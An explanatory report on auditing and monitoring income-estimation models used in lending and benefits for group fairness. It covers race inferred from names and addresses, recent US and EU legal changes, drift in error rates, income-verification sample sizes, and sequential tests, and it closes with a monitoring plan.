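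Lenders often have no record of applicants' race, so analysts commonly infer it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that mistakes in the inferred race can hide real differences. Suppose a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are White, and 5% of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates are 49% and 35%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. This calculation assumes the mistakes are random. In the study they were related to the neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth, so an auditor can't simply scale the gap back up.

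**Applicants.** Unlike a researcher with a census file, an organisation may learn the true incomes only of the people it accepts. It can then calculate precision but not the true positive rate, because it doesn't know how many qualifying people it turned away. Janz and Nimeh describe a similar problem in Jordan, where officials visit eligible households to verify their details but often don't visit those far from qualifying. Filters change base rates, as the benchmark showed, and this matters more here. The most direct remedy would be to check the incomes of a random sample of refused applicants.

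A card issuer's cutoff depends on the minimum payment and the customer's other debts, not on a fixed $50,000. For an aid agency, a low estimate is the favourable outcome and places are limited, so a correction that adds households from one group removes households from another. Gaps and accuracy losses should still vary with the cutoff in these settings, but the amounts will differ from those in the benchmark. An agency also has options that the benchmark lacks. It can vary the size of payments, or spend money on more places instead of better predictions, a trade-off that *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* says researchers have rarely studied.

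Unlike people in a census file, applicants can react to a model. A community activist in one Jordanian village said he had six or seven cars registered in his name so that their real owners could apply. Janz and Nimeh compared similar households over two years and found that recorded car ownership rose by 12 percentage points among those not receiving payments and hardly changed among those who were. Beneficiaries may have avoided buying cars to stay eligible, registered them to relatives, or been unable to afford them. Results from UCI Adult and ACSIncome don't help to choose between these explanations. If people do change what the formula measures, it will be less accurate in use than on old survey data.

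### US lending law

Regulation Z requires an income model to be statistically sound but doesn't specify a fairness metric. A model could meet an overall accuracy standard while underestimating one group's incomes. Under the regulation's commentary, however, issuers must consider credit scores and other additional factors in a way consistent with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics.

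Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The wording dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB proposed removing the test that November. Its final rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes it as largely unchanged from the proposal.

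The Bureau will therefore no longer use statistical evidence of disparate impact to enforce the Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept this reading of the Act. Disparate treatment remains illegal, so a lender that deliberately lowered women's estimated incomes would still break the law. But an unintended gap of the kind that most census experiments measure is now much less likely to lead to federal action. The four-fifths convention was never a lending standard, but an auditor can still use it as a warning sign.

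Separate decision thresholds for women and men would normally be disparate treatment. Special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups, used to offer a limited way around this. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from defining such programmes by certain protected characteristics, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples. Commercial lenders in the US therefore generally can't use separate thresholds, the correction that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison on ACSIncome.

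### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A model that estimates income for either purpose would probably count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders that use these systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

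None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for credit and benefits systems to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, ordinary EU data protection and equality law still applies.

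The amendment has already changed what auditors may do with sensitive data, such as data on race and health. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the new Article 4a allows organisations to process these data to address bias if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. The earlier permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the new one also covers organisations that use those systems, among others. A European bank could therefore have a legal basis for measuring error rates by ethnicity directly, instead of guessing it from surnames. Sex isn't in the special category of sensitive data, so an audit by sex doesn't need this permission.

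The Act doesn't specify whether to use demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, and it doesn't expressly allow or forbid separate thresholds. Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, which fits methods that use race only during training. The permission may not extend to using each applicant's race in the decision itself, as separate thresholds do. Even if it did, a lender would have to justify the different treatment under equality law.

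## Monitoring the model after deployment

A model that passed its audit can become unfair after deployment because the applicants change from year to year. The organisation may not notice, because it often learns applicants' true incomes late or never and doesn't know their race.

### Shifts between states and years

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in selection rates both changed substantially, and either could get better or worse. Separate decision thresholds that achieved demographic parity in the training state could fail to do so elsewhere.

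A newer experiment had a similar result for error rates. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 states whose populations were 68% to 95% White. Models corrected during or after training exceeded the target gap in all 11 states. The paper's own method, which aims to keep the gap steady when the mix of groups changes, came closest to the target.

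Results were much steadier over time. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a correction.

The likely reason is that people's incomes changed more than their other characteristics. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared 2014 with 2018 within states and measured a shift of 0.1 in the income label and less than 0.01 in every feature. An unchanged model predicts from the features alone, so its selection rates stay the same if the features do.

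Suppose that in 2014, 400 of 1,000 people are above the cutoff and the model selects 350 people, 280 of them correctly. By 2018, pay rises have moved another 50 people above the cutoff, 15 of whom the model already selects. The model still selects 350 people, but its true positive rate has fallen from 70% to 66% and its accuracy from 81% to 79%. A constant parity gap is therefore poor evidence that error rates are stable. Ding and colleagues report similar results for other fairness criteria, but an auditor has to measure those separately.

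These were also calm years. US consumer prices rose by about 6% between 2014 and 2018 but by about 25% between 2018 and 2024, which should have moved many more people across a fixed $50,000 cutoff. Evidence from after 2020 is thinner and mostly concerns other tasks:

- *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) found that American Community Survey data from 2015 to 2021 differed less between years than between places.
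- *Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* (2026) trained a model on a 2019 survey of health spending and tested it on the 2021 survey. The AUC fell only from 0.863 to 0.846, but this doesn't show whether some groups lost more than others.
- Ceross and Zhu trained a model on 2013 data to predict employment and tested it in 29 states on every year from 2014 to 2024 except 2020, when the Census Bureau released only experimental survey weights.

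Ceross and Zhu also tested whether regular retraining helps. Retraining narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by an average of 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when survey weights were used. In both cases, the false positive rate for Black people was higher after retraining. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, but they show why an auditor should check each group's rates as well as the gap after an update.

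A gap can also change while the model and its outputs stay the same. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where officials value each home once every three years. In the southern suburbs, they had valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. Prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which reduced this disparity by nearly a fifth before officials changed any valuations. In 2023, just as price growth stalled, the county introduced a boosted-tree model there, and the new valuations were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest.

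Income estimates could drift in the same way. If pay rises fastest in low-wage jobs, an old model will increasingly underestimate the incomes of people in those jobs. Retraining on recent data corrects this only if the trend continues.

### Late and missing incomes

Selection rates are available as soon as the model makes its predictions, but calculating error rates, precision and calibration requires true incomes, which become available later. Kher and colleagues account for this delay in their method for choosing between models in use, which updates the parity gap immediately but updates equal opportunity and equalized odds only after the labels arrive. For annual income, that may not happen until the person files a tax return.

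Monitoring only selection rates is risky because it can miss large gaps in true positive rates. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained a neural network on UCI Adult with a demographic parity constraint. The network's selection rates for women and men differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but its true positive rates differed by 32.3 percentage points.

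An organisation can estimate the true positive rate by checking the incomes of a random sample of rejected applicants. Suppose a model selects 1,550 of 10,000 women, and the organisation checks 200 of those selected and 800 of the rest.

| | Women | Checked | Found above the cutoff | Estimated total above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,550 | 200 | 85 | 659 |
| Not selected | 8,450 | 800 | 42 | 444 |

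The estimated true positive rate is 659 / (659 + 444), or 60%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the women who weren't selected, because each high earner found among them represents more than ten others. Most of the checks should therefore go to this group. Checking 1,000 women at random would give a margin of about 9 points.

Detecting a small gap takes far more checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d between true positive rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

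n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / d²

high earners in each group. For rates of 60% and 55%, n is about 1,530. If 11% of women and 30% of men are above the cutoff, as in UCI Adult, the auditor has to check about 13,900 women and 5,100 men. An organisation that verifies 100 women's incomes a week would need more than two and a half years. A five-point gap in selection rates, such as 25% against 20%, needs only about 1,100 people per group and no income checks.

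Most organisations could not afford to look for a five-point gap in true positive rates every month. They can instead pool results over a longer period, settle for detecting only larger gaps, or check more of the people whose scores are just below the decision threshold, where missed high earners are most common. The last option requires weighting each result by how likely the person was to be checked.

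### When nobody recorded race

The best-known method of inferring race from names and addresses, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census statistics on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race given surname and neighbourhood) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(neighbourhood given race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying each race's share of the surname by its rate of living in the neighbourhood gives a ratio of 3 to 1, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

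An earlier example showed that random mistakes in inferred race can shrink the measured gap between groups. But the mistakes usually aren't random, and they can enlarge the gap instead, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018). In a version of their example, 70 White and 30 Black applicants live in a rich neighbourhood, and 30 White and 70 Black applicants live in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants. An auditor who assigns everybody the more common race in their neighbourhood would measure approval rates of 100% and 0%.

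Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probability that they belong to it. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a White person and 0.3 of a Black person. This method gives the correct answer for the first lender below but not for the second. The second lender, which is invented, approves 90% of White and 70% of Black applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of White and 10% of Black applicants in the poor one.

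| | True gap | Assigning the likelier race | Weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by neighbourhood alone | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also favours White applicants within each neighbourhood | 44 points | 68 points | 27 points |

Weighting understates the second lender's gap because it assigns Black and White neighbours the same approval rate. It therefore misses the differences between neighbours that an auditor looking for discrimination most wants to find.

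Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. When race was estimated from location alone, assigning each applicant a single race overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting by the probability of each race understated them. Assigning a race only when its probability was above 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants unclassified. These biases matter in practice because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimated race in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender.

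*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally can't determine the true gap. An auditor can still calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data. The second lender approves 84 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood. Only 30 of the 100 are Black, so between 14 and 30 of those approved must be Black. In the poor neighbourhood, the 16 people it approves could all be White or all be Black. Combining the extremes gives a gap between 8 and 72 points. The range is wide, but it rules out equal approval rates. For the first lender, the same calculation gives exactly 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision.

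Adding surnames would usually narrow the range. But the calculation relies on the assumption that applicants from each neighbourhood have the same racial mix as its residents, which may be wrong if a lender advertises mainly to one group. A voluntary survey of applicants could test this, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

### Testing every week

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is fair. If an auditor runs it on new data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Retesting all the data collected so far each week lowers that chance only to about a third, because the tests overlap.

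One solution is to use a stricter significance level for each test, but real problems then take longer to detect. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that an auditor can check after every prediction. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model selects women and men at the same rate:

1. Start with an imaginary $1.
2. Before seeing the next two predictions, one for a man and one for a woman, choose a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only past results. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours men.
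3. Multiply the money by 1 + λ × (man's prediction − woman's prediction), where a prediction is 1 for "above the cutoff" and 0 for "below".
4. Conclude that the model is unfair if the money ever reaches $20. Otherwise return to step 2.

With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20% if the model selects only the man, shrinks by 20% if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the selection rates are equal, no betting strategy can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks.

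If the model selects 25% of men and 15.5% of women, an auditor who knew the best stake in advance would need a little over 200 pairs on average to detect the gap. In practice the auditor has to learn the stake during the test, which takes longer. Halving the gap makes the test take roughly four times as long. Testing equal opportunity still requires income checks, because the auditor uses only people whose verified incomes are above the cutoff. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 60% and 55% would take nearly 1,200 pairs of these people, even with the best stake.

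An auditor who tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points subtracts 0.05 from the difference in step 3. This version needs two sets of bets, one for each direction of the gap, and each has to reach $40 for every $1 it started with.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated conventional tests on three datasets, including a census task about public health insurance. Repeating a conventional test without adjustment was occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. At any given false alarm rate, the betting test was almost always fastest. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change and kept its false alarm guarantee, while the adjusted conventional test sometimes exceeded its false alarm limit.

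Pitsiorlas and colleagues applied a different sequential test to income models, allowing a gap of up to 5 points between women and men. The test compares the best explanation of the data in which the gap exceeds 5 points with the best one in which it doesn't. It reports a violation when the data are about 16 times as likely under the first explanation, and compliance when they are nearly 5 times as likely under the second. The table shows the results for one neural network on each dataset, with 20 runs per row and at most 4,000 people per run.

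| | True gap | Average number of people checked | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACSIncome, California, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| UCI Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| UCI Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

An audit can confirm a large gap quickly, but it often remains undecided when the gap is near the tolerance. For UCI Adult's true positive rates, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that testing all 3,362 high earners at once gave the right answer every time. This comparison is unfair to the sequential test because they calculated the "true" gap from those same people. Their stopping rule also lacks the exact guarantee of the betting test.

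A simpler tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far a gap exceeds a limit. Narla set the limit at 10 points, allowed 1 point of slack, and triggered an alert once the total excess passed 10 points. A gap of 13 points therefore adds 2 points each week and triggers an alert in the sixth week, while a gap of 25 points triggers one immediately. Narla tested the method only on simulated drift.

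In the version used by *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors medical risk models, the total can't fall below zero, so a long period with small gaps doesn't delay a later alert. However, this version will eventually raise false alarms. *KAISEN* reports both the delay before the monitor detects a real change and the average time between false alarms, because a developer can improve either figure by making the other worse. CUSUM works well for early warnings, but a betting test provides stronger grounds for concluding that the model is unfair.

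### A monitoring plan

For every prediction, the organisation should log the date, model version, features, score, decision threshold and final decision, including any change by staff. It should store recorded or estimated group membership separately, so that auditors can use it but the model can't. For each income check, it should log the result, the date the result arrived and the person's chance of being selected for the check.

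| When | What to test | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Selection rates, score distributions and missing values by group, with a CUSUM on the signed parity gap | Look for data errors, then verify more incomes |
| As verified incomes arrive | True and false positive rates by group, with a sequential test against a tolerance set before launch | Suspend automatic decisions for the affected use |
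| Every quarter | Calibration by group on recent verified incomes | Retrain |
| When wages, prices or the mix of applicants shift | Base rates, and the cutoff's percentile in each group | Bring the next full audit forward |
| Before an update or a move to a new region | Old and new models on the same verified people, with each group's rates | Keep the old model, or don't expand |
| At least once a year | The full audit, including proxies and several cutoffs | Depends on the cause |

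The fourth row follows from Liu's argument that audits should keep pace with changes in the market, whereas existing rules generally require them on a fixed schedule or when the system changes. An income model may need an extra audit after a large rise in the minimum wage, even if its code hasn't changed.

Poor calibration is a good reason to retrain, because it suggests that the link between features and income has changed. If the only problem is a gap in true positive rates, which even a well-calibrated model can have, the organisation should look for better features, consider a lawful correction, or send more borderline cases to staff.

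The organization using the model should withdraw it if a sequential test confirms an error-rate gap above the tolerance and no available correction can bring the gap within that tolerance. The organization should also stop using the model if it can't verify enough incomes to estimate the error rates. Either decision is easier with a replacement ready, such as asking applicants for payslips.
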